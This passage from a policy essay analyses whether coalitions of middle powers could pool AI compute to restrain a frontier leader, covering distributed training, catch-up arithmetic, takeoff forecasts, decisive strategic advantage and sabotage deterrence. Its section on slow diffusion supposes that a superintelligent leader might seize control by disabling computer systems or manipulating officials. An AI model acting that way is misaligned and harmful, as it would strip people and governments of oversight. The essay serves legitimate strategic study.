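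Only the CERN for AI would create a frontier developer outside both the United States and China, and it would start with the fewest resources. Belfield's partnership might restrain the United States from within if allies had a real vote over how to use the model. But the United States would contribute most of the chips and companies, so it would have little reason to accept a rule that let them outvote it. The Carnegie coalition would make democracies stronger as a group without giving the weaker members any control over an American company's model.

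### Training one model at several sites

A coalition without one giant data center would have to train its model across several sites. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets the sites combine their results far less often than once per step. Each site trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data for perhaps several hundred steps, then sends the changes in its weights to the other sites. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start again.

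Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, each training step takes 20 seconds, and exchanging results between sites over a long-distance link takes 40 seconds. If the sites exchange results after every step, their chips compute only a third of the time. If they exchange results after every 100 steps, the chips compute for 2,000 seconds between exchanges, which is 98 percent of the time.

However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computing. In the first experiments, with models of up to 400 million parameters, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Google researchers later found that the method still worked well in models of up to 10 billion parameters. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, sends the changes in pieces while the chips keep working, which further reduces waiting.

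Others have tried these methods over the ordinary internet. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents. The chips were busy 83 percent of the time, or 96 percent when only American machines were used. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters, and its developers called its training the largest run of this kind. Participants trained for about 20 minutes between exchanges of roughly 70 seconds, so their chips were busy about 94 percent of the time.

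Covenant-72B learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (72 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet. Slow connections explain only a small part of that gap, because the internet projects used very few chips; INTELLECT-1 never had more than 112 at once. Google used about a hundred times as much computing as Covenant-72B to train its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, but it had its own fast network and did not disclose how far apart the sites were.

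Governments could also lay dedicated fiber between a few large sites. If all seven gigafactories reached their minimum full size and lost a tenth of their output to communication, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about 27 days, while one large gigafactory would need almost five months. The sites' total computing capacity is a bigger problem than the connections between them. Belfield cites a projection that a frontier training run could use 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030. The same seven sites would need more than 26 years for a run of that size, even if they lost nothing to communication.

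When a model is trained at several sites, each site needs a complete copy of the weights, so every host government could keep a working model if it left the project. That may persuade smaller members to join, because they would not depend on the country with the main data center. The extra copies also give thieves more targets. If each of seven sites had an independent 5 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 30 percent. Belfield's proposal depends on frontier training staying concentrated in a few huge, visible sites, and he accepts that advances in distributed training would weaken the case for it.

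### Who pays and who waits

Pooling tempts each country to let others pay. Suppose ten countries benefit equally from a shared model. A country that adds €1 billion gets only a tenth of the extra benefit, so it will contribute too little unless it also gets benefits the others don't share. The same temptation led states to pass the buck in the 1930s.

The EU reduces the problem by selling computing time instead of giving everyone a share of a common model. Each government gets the computing time it pays for, and those that host a site also get the investment. Eighteen of the 27 member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, but the Netherlands and Belgium are among those that have not. A signatory without a site can decide later how much time to buy, so it can wait to see whether the others build anything.

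Pooling is also difficult because each government would rather pay for a site at home. The tender allows joint bids with one site in each country, and Portugal has been negotiating such a bid with Spain. At least one site in each bid must have 75,000 H100-equivalents at full size. This rule prevents a bid from spreading its chips too thinly, but the seven projects would still divide Europe's compute among competing operators.

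The gigafactory countries mostly have to build the compute they would pool, whereas military allies can pool forces they already have. Reaching agreement has also taken time that a single company would not have needed. Some of the delay may produce stronger consortia, as Virkkunen argues. But several parliaments now have to approve budgets before the first contract, and in a crisis they would have to act much faster than they have since 2025.

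### What a coalition would leak

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in a 2019 post that a leader could become dominant even if AI progressed fairly gradually. The discussion of that post included an objection to coalitions. A coalition large enough to match the leader has many members who need to share their discoveries with each other, and some of those discoveries will reach the leader. The leader doesn't need to share its own discoveries and can keep them secret. The coalition may therefore fall behind even if it does more research in total.

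A simple model shows when this happens. Let *C* and *L* be the yearly progress that the coalition and the leader make on their own. A share *p* of the coalition's progress leaks to the leader, and a share *q* of the leader's leaks back. If their discoveries don't overlap, the coalition gains ground only if

*C* × (1 − *p*) > *L* × (1 − *q*)

If 80 percent of the coalition's progress leaks and only 20 percent of the leader's does, the coalition has to make more than four times as much progress as the leader to get ahead. If it cuts its own leaks to 40 percent, it needs only a third more progress than the leader. Tight security can therefore help the coalition more than several extra members would.

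The model leaves out chips, which, unlike ideas, cannot leak. A leader gains little from learning a coalition's training method if the coalition's main strength is having more chips. But middle powers have far fewer chips than the leader, so a larger part of what they could contribute is good ideas, which are the easiest thing to copy. The objection is therefore most serious for a middle-power project like the CERN for AI. In Belfield's partnership, the leader is already a member, so leaks to it would matter only if it later left.

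Leaders cannot keep everything secret either. Their employees change jobs, their customers can study what the models do, and open-weight developers have stayed about four months behind. A coalition could also restrict its best research to a small group at one secure site, although governments outside that group might question whether they were getting enough for their money. Leaks matter least if the coalition mainly wants AI to defend its own networks, because it loses little if the leader learns the same methods of fixing software. It might choose to publish those methods.

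### American chips and Leicht's alternative

A European fleet would also depend on American suppliers for the gigafactories' chips, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. After a trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure the chips. Under the tender, bidders are encouraged to add European-designed chips in the expansion phase, and a European software system is expected within four years of opening, which could mean 2032 or later.

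If relations broke down, Washington could block exports of new chips to Europe, much as it has done with China. Europe's installed chips would keep running but would soon fall behind without replacements. A coalition that included the United States would have a more reliable supply while it lasted, but it could hardly use those chips to restrain the United States.

An embargo would also carry risks for Washington. The most advanced chip factories cannot work without lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. These suppliers give middle powers some influence over the United States, even without a frontier model. Middle powers would be reluctant to use it, because ASML and the Korean memory makers earn much of their income from the same AI boom, and some of ASML's key components come from the United States.

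The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should look for leverage outside frontier development. According to Schwab and colleagues, he regards their push for sovereign AI as a misjudged reflex that will leave them on a "permanent periphery", where they suffer AI's disruption and receive few of its gains. He also doubts they can restrain frontier developers by law. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and the American government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Leicht concludes that middle powers can achieve more by governing how people and companies use AI.

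The size and timing of the gigafactories support Leicht's doubts about competing at the frontier. But Schwab and colleagues' survey of 20 jurisdictions shows that middle powers have not built much legal leverage either. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are binding law, and none outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. Most of the binding duties fall on businesses that buy or use AI. This fits Leicht's advice to concentrate on deployment, but it gives governments little direct leverage over the leading developers.

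As long as the leaders keep selling access, a middle power can use the best models without paying to build its own, and a frontier project looks like a poor investment. If they stop, as OpenAI threatened to do with Cursor, a country with no compute has no substitute. Having enough compute to run open-weight models insures against that and costs far less than a frontier project. With half of their chips on inference, the seven gigafactories could run about two million copies of an open-weight model in their first phase, under the same illustrative assumptions used to estimate 200,000 copies for DeepSeek. Those copies would be months behind the best models, but they could keep important services running.

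### Pooling among companies

Companies can combine their compute without waiting for governments. The simplest way is a lease like the one between SpaceX and Anthropic, which competition law generally treats as an ordinary sale. A joint project between competitors gets closer scrutiny, because the partners might also agree on prices, divide up customers or stop trying to beat each other's models.

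European competition law automatically exempts joint research between competitors if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 percent and they avoid restrictions such as price-fixing. Small followers could probably qualify, but regulators would first have to define the market, and a European company with a small share worldwide might have a much larger share of public-sector AI at home. If the partners set up a lasting independent company, they may also need merger clearance. The Commission's first review takes 25 working days, and a full investigation takes several more months.

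In the United States, a 1984 law that Congress later extended to joint production tells courts to weigh the benefits of such ventures against the harm to competition. Partners who notify the authorities face only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. The law does not protect companies that use a joint project as cover for fixing prices or dividing up customers.

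Competition law is therefore a smaller obstacle to a venture between two weak developers than to one that includes a leader. If OpenAI and Google combined their computing fleets, regulators would have good reason to object, and the merged fleet would be harder for anyone else to check. The law could still slow followers in a crisis, because lawyers would want to settle what the partners may tell each other before engineers share designs and customer forecasts.

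The US government can remove some of the antitrust risk of pooling compute by sponsoring a voluntary agreement between competitors under the Defense Production Act. The agreement gives companies a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency arranged one for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, which took effect in August 2020, about five months after the national emergency began. A similar agreement could let American followers pool their AI chips, but the defense would not apply in European courts.

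## Mobilization time against takeoff time

A coalition that needs three years to build its data centers can restrain a leader only if the leader is still within reach when they open. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. An actor can have this advantage without using it. Takeoff time is the time in which AI progress, sped up by AI itself, carries the leader from a modest lead to one that rivals cannot contest. A multipolar check holds if

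detection time + decision time + mobilization time < takeoff time

Suppose followers take three months to notice that the leader's progress has sped up, two months to agree on a response, and four months to get more chips running, as xAI did with its first cluster in Memphis. They need nine months, which leaves three to spare if takeoff lasts a year. If takeoff lasts six months, they are too late, and building faster would hardly help, because noticing and agreeing alone take five months.

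### The catch-up formula

More chips do not put a follower level with a leader that is also adding chips. Let *R* be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and let *g*<sub>L</sub> and *g*<sub>F</sub> be the factors by which the leader's and follower's fleets grow each year. The follower draws level after *t* years, when *g*<sub>F</sub><sup>*t*</sup> = *R* × *g*<sub>L</sub><sup>*t*</sup>. Solving for *t* gives

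*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln(*g*<sub>F</sub> ÷ *g*<sub>L</sub>)

A follower catches up only if its compute grows faster than the leader's. If the leader starts with four times as much compute and quadruples it every year, a follower whose compute grows eightfold each year needs ln 4 ÷ ln 2, or two years, to catch up. By then the leader's compute has grown 16-fold and the follower's 64-fold.

The table keeps the leader's growth at fourfold a year, which was OpenAI's rate through 2025. The first row uses OpenAI's advantage over DeepSeek's reported fleet.

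| Leader's advantage | Follower grows sixfold a year | Follower grows eightfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 87 times | 11 years | 6.4 years |
| 4 times | 3.4 years | 2 years |

One large transfer can replace years of rapid building. If Beijing gave DeepSeek a fifth of China's official total, OpenAI's advantage would fall from 87 times to just under four times. DeepSeek would need about two years of eightfold growth to catch up, instead of more than six.

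The formula assumes steady growth, which is more realistic for physical chips than for software. If the leader's AI also found ways to get ten times as much work from each chip every year, and kept them secret, the leader's effective compute would grow fortyfold a year. A follower whose compute grew eightfold a year would fall further behind, even though its stock of chips was growing faster than the leader's.

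### Estimates of takeoff time

Forecasts of a very fast takeoff usually rest on such software gains. Once AI systems can do all the work of human AI researchers, they can improve their own software without more chips, which makes them better researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model this process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their results depend on how much automation initially speeds up research, how far software can improve, how much work researchers duplicate as their number grows, and the returns to research, *r*.

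Roughly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In a simplified version with a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>(1/*r* − 1)</sup> times as long as the one before. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling takes four months. If *r* is 2, progress accelerates. The second doubling takes 2.8 months and the third takes two, so ten doublings take just over 13 months. If *r* is 0.5, the second doubling takes eight months and the third takes 16, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

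Davidson and Houlden guess about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten years. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace from chips and software combined, although in their model all the gains come from software. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. Replying to readers of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two agreed that the limits to software are more uncertain than in the model, which would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

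The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes a shorter takeoff, in which AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by December, nine months later. The project has since revised its dates more than once, but the length of the takeoff matters more for followers than the year it starts.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets a stricter standard, calling a takeoff self-sustaining only if AI can keep accelerating progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, wanted to know whether to expect progress to speed up, and two of its staff wrote the paper with seven other economists (METR, *Economics of recursive self improvement*, 2026). The paper derives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration in each of its models and warns against assuming that full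 automation is enough.

The feedback does not yet look self-sustaining by this standard. Developers are still adding researchers and multiplying their chips every year, so rapid progress alone cannot show that AI would keep accelerating without those additions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to having agents write entire files. This is feedback, but it could fade if the supply of chips stopped growing. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's research agents to a robot that helps pick apples but gets only the low-hanging ones. Such agents would give the leader a burst of progress and then leave the harder problems to people.

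The table shows how much progress, measured in years at today's pace, would happen during a short and a long mobilization.

| Speed of AI progress | In 4 months | In 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 0.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 times as fast | 1 year | 4.5 years |
| 10 times as fast | 3.3 years | 15 years |

The last figure is probably too high, because software may reach its limits within 18 months. The same arithmetic applies to followers' present lag. A four-month lag in models equals a year of progress at today's pace if the pace triples, and more than three years if it rises tenfold.

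A takeoff that also needs new hardware would give followers more time. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish improvements in AI software from improvements in chip technology and increases in chip production. Better software can spread through an existing data center very quickly, but new chips have to come from factories that take years to build.

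### Equal weights and unequal compute

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a follower suddenly gets the leader's model. Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in February 2027. The Chinese government has already begun merging its companies' AI research and moving chips to one secure site. But China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain alone has about 20 percent.

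OpenBrain uses its larger fleet to develop two more generations of models by September. China is then about two months behind, a smaller gap than the real one in 2026. But OpenBrain's AI researchers are making algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast as humans would alone, so its two-month lead equals roughly eight years of progress at the human pace.

A follower with much less compute would fall behind even faster. Suppose the leader has 17 times as many chips and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The leader then does research about four times as fast. If it makes ten years of progress per year, the follower makes about 2.4. Six months after the theft, the leader is almost four years of progress ahead. The follower could close this gap by stealing the newer weights, but it would have to keep stealing them to keep up.

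The leader can mobilize too. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American president uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent and its advantage over all of China from less than twofold to just over fourfold. By the catch-up formula, if China's fleet were growing twice as fast as OpenBrain's, China would need about nine months to close the gap that existed before the transfer and about two years to close the one after it.

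The scenario is fiction, and its authors chose the shares and speeds by judgment.

### How large a lead has to be

Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a decisive lead was possible even if AI brought continuous growth, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Under that assumption, he gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

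He argued from military history that 30 years of technological progress could be decisive. In his view, Germany's forces of 1939 would have been far superior to those of the whole world in 1910, and a single new warship could sometimes defeat an entire older fleet. If progress became 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth the same 30 years, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be enough.

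The Gulf War offers some support. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* uses it to show what a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, yet it lost more than 3,000 tanks while the coalition lost 31 in a ground war that lasted 100 hours. But the coalition had first spent more than five months moving its forces to the region, and Iraq did little to stop it.

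Kokotajlo also argued that secrecy could let one project get far ahead without out-innovating everyone else combined. A project that keeps its own discoveries private can still use everything that others publish, so it knows more than any rival, works slightly faster and adds to its private discoveries more quickly. He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research.

Kokotajlo equated a six-month lead during takeoff with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but a speedup of 10 to 100 times makes six months equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. The lower half of that range is below his own 30-year standard.

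Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose view of takeoff Kokotajlo had borrowed, objected that secrecy costs money. Companies let others use their discoveries because the income pays for more research, so a project that refuses to sell will soon fall behind in research compared with competitors that trade. A project whose technology made it far more productive than everyone else could take over simply by selling products. Christiano also thought a project with more compute than all the others combined would need a large share of world spending, which would make it more like a coalition of states than a company. But he agreed that a major power could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

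Developers in 2026 have partly escaped the choice between selling and hoarding. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access over the internet while keeping their weights and methods secret, so they can earn money without revealing everything behind their products. They are also buying chips much faster than the rest of the world. Christiano's objection remains strong against a secretive laboratory funded by investors, but it is weaker against a leader with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

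Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his own argument. He had treated a lead in secret discoveries as if it were a lead in time. If a leader has 100 secret discoveries and a follower makes 100 discoveries a year, the follower is a year behind. But if general progress makes the follower ten times as productive, it can make the same 100 discoveries in about five weeks. The leader would then need 1,000 secret discoveries to stay a year ahead.

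Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars speeding up on a highway ramp. The car that starts three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead, even as the distance between them grows. But if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as public research does, the gap in seconds shrinks. The leader therefore keeps its time advantage only if it produces a large share of the progress itself. He still thought that a company responsible for 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of takeoff would probably have a large enough share.

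This correction helps followers that can use new discoveries immediately. It helps much less when they lack chips, because public research does not make hardware such as electrical transformers arrive ten times sooner. A reader also suggested that dominance might depend on how many secret discoveries a leader has, regardless of how quickly others could repeat them, and Kokotajlo said this might be right. For example, a secret way to disable an opponent's defenses could matter even if the opponent would have found it a month later.

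### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country could also become dominant through economic growth alone. Tom Davidson considers this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, their relative size stays the same. But once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to make more workers, which produce more output. Growth could then become faster as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with

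*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*<sub>0</sub> × *t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the starting output and *k* sets the speed. According to this equation, output heads toward infinity at a particular date, and a larger economy gets there sooner. Take one economy twice the size of another. When the larger one has covered 90 percent of the time to that date, it has grown tenfold and the smaller one by a factor of only 1.8, so it is 11 times as large. Real growth would hit physical limits, but Davidson thinks output could first come to double within weeks.

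Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries got the same AI and traded with each other, they would outgrow the United States. The leader therefore has to reach more than half of world output before that happens. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. Counted as a single bloc, the United States and its allies are already above half.

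Diffusion is the objection he takes most seriously. Followers can copy products, steal plans or train their models on the outputs of the leader's models. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing that the model did better when it computed for longer, made similar models easier to reproduce. AI would also need factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. For example, if an American AI told German workers how to build robots in a German plant, the robots would be in Germany.

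Forethought therefore concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The government would have to block profitable sales and accept slower growth for a time. Davidson thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip controls against authoritarian countries. Followers inside that bloc would share in the growth, while those outside would have to respond before the bloc outgrew them.

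### RAND's simulations

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma models a leader and a follower to try to work out when an early lead fades and when it compounds. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. Better technology encourages wider deployment, which produces experience that improves the technology, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But copying, saturated markets and the follower's investment shrink the gaps.

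The leader can run away in several ways. Its technology can improve itself, so that a larger gap grows faster. Without this, technology and deployment can still reinforce each other if

*β* × *ρ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub> × *λ*<sub>z</sub>

*β* is how strongly deployment improves technology, *ρ* is how strongly technology increases deployment, and the two *λ* terms are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would otherwise fade. If both gaps fade at 0.2 a year, the right side is 0.04, and a *β* and *ρ* of 0.3 each are enough to exceed it. A shortage of hardware can break this loop, but the leader can also spend its higher income on hardware that the follower cannot afford.

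Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The two sides converged in about 20 percent of them, and in about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96 percent of those cases, and almost all the rest came from reinvestment in hardware.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew *λ*<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. At −0.14, a fourfold technology advantage shrinks to twofold in five years. At 0.50, a twofold advantage becomes fourfold in about 17 months. Any value above zero means progress is self-reinforcing. Since five eighths of the range is above zero, about that share of the runs had self-reinforcement built in from the outset, and such runs practically always diverge in the model.

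The upper limit is also based on guesses. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast and took four as the midpoint. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for overall technology and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader. If only an eighth stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.26, and fewer than half of the runs would involve self-reinforcement.

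He also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. The most effective response he tested, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and expansion. The table shows how many of the 100-fold gaps this response prevented.

| Strength of denial | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
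|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |

The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs. A milder policy, which mostly tried to keep the leader's products out of other markets, did much worse. Even at full strength, it prevented less than 1 percent of the gaps in the middle column. Acting sooner helped, and strong denial that began early prevented about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases.

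The simulations are more informative about slowing a leader than about catching up with one, because most of the changes represent restrictions on the leader and none tests a follower that doubles its compute in a few months. The model also has only two sides, so it cannot show what happens when followers form an alliance or when a third country sells chips to both sides.

The timing is less alarming than the shares. Sytsma reports a median of about ten years to a 100-fold gap with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years. Most of the mobilizations from the world wars to xAI took less than ten years. But followers would have to act long before the gap reached 100-fold, and a leader with a much smaller economic advantage might already have a decisive military advantage.

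### Slow diffusion as a limit on the leader

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products. People and organizations have to change how they work before a technology has much effect. For example, factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which includes much of what an army does.

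Slow adoption delays the leader as well as followers. A leader with a model ten years ahead still has to test it, connect it to weapons and data, and persuade officers to rely on it. The Pentagon took seven months just to replace one model with others of similar ability. If the leader needs years to turn better models into military or economic power, followers have those years to copy the models and prepare their defenses.

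A follower could even lead in adoption. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* attributes such a strategy to Beijing, which would accept models one or two years behind the American ones and put them into robots, drones and missile targeting faster. In military terms, China would have less latent power from its models but more mobilized power. The essay adds that this strategy makes sense mainly for a country that does not expect AI to improve itself rapidly, since a two-year lag would otherwise be much more dangerous.

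The argument from slow diffusion is strongest for power that depends on factories, soldiers or millions of customers. It is weaker for AI research and cyberattacks, which a leader can carry out from its own data centers without anyone else having to change how they work. A leader could therefore reach superintelligence while most firms were still learning to use much earlier AI agents. It would not yet have the factories and armies to take control by force, but it might gain control in other ways, such as by disabling computer systems or manipulating officials. Nobody knows how much a leader could achieve by those means alone.

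### Defense with less than parity

The catch-up formula gives the time a follower needs to match the leader, which may be more than it needs to restrain it. If a follower needs only a fraction *f* of the leader's compute, the formula becomes

*t* = ln(*f* × *R*) ÷ ln(*g*<sub>F</sub> ÷ *g*<sub>L</sub>)

A follower with an 87th of the leader's compute, growing twice as fast, needs 6.4 years to reach parity and 3.1 years to reach a tenth of the leader's compute. If a 90th is enough to resist the leader, the follower can already do so.

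Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which much less than parity was enough. In the 1950s, the United States had a far larger stockpile than the Soviet Union but could not count on destroying every Soviet weapon. Several possible AI followers, including China, Russia, Britain and France, already have nuclear weapons and could retaliate without leading AI models. The leader would have to find and disable enough of those weapons, including ones on submarines, before it could safely ignore them.

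Software security may also favor a weaker defender in some respects. The defender can inspect its own code, restrict access to its networks and disconnect its most important systems, while an attacker has to find a way in from outside. A few hundred thousand copies of a decent model could check a great deal of software, even if the leader had millions.

But a defender also has to install the fixes on every exposed machine, while an attacker may need only one unprotected machine. Hospitals and power companies often update their systems slowly, however many flaws an AI finds. A defender with a much weaker model could also lose because additional copies of that model may all miss a flaw that the leader's model can find. Whether a defender can succeed with less than parity therefore depends on how much weaker its model is and how much protection is running before an attack.

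### Deterrence by sabotage

Followers could also try to stop the leader from pulling away. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals will act against any state that makes a bid for AI dominance. They might steal its secrets, corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Each state expects such a response and so has reason to hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

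This proposal largely removes mobilization from the timing test. China and Russia already have hackers and missiles, so they would need only to detect the leader's bid and decide what to do, without comparable models or a large fleet of chips. AI data centers are also large, fragile and hard to hide, and damage to transformers or cooling could stop one for months. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* warns more generally against assuming that nobody else would react to the United States. It distinguishes the claim that AI could in theory give the United States a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could get one in practice.

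Detection is the main difficulty. An observer can count new buildings and power lines, but a software intelligence explosion could take place inside data centers that have been running for years. A rival might learn of it only from a spy or from the new model's effects. The rival would also have to distinguish a dangerous acceleration from an ordinary research success. It could miss its chance to act while waiting for certainty, or start a war by acting on a false alarm.

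The threat may also fail if the leader has prepared for it. In *AI 2027*, the United States responds to the theft of Agent-2 with cyberattacks on China's AI program, but they do little damage because China has moved many of its chips to a site cut off from the internet. A developer can also keep copies of its weights elsewhere and train at several sites, so that an attacker has to destroy more targets. This makes the attacker's threat less believable if the leader can retaliate. Even a successful attack might only delay the project and make the government behind it more determined, as happened after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor.

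Leaders can use sabotage as well. A government that fears losing its lead could attack a follower's half-finished data centers before they provide any protection, much as Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished reactor. The threat would be most effective against middle powers with a few large sites and no nuclear weapons of their own.
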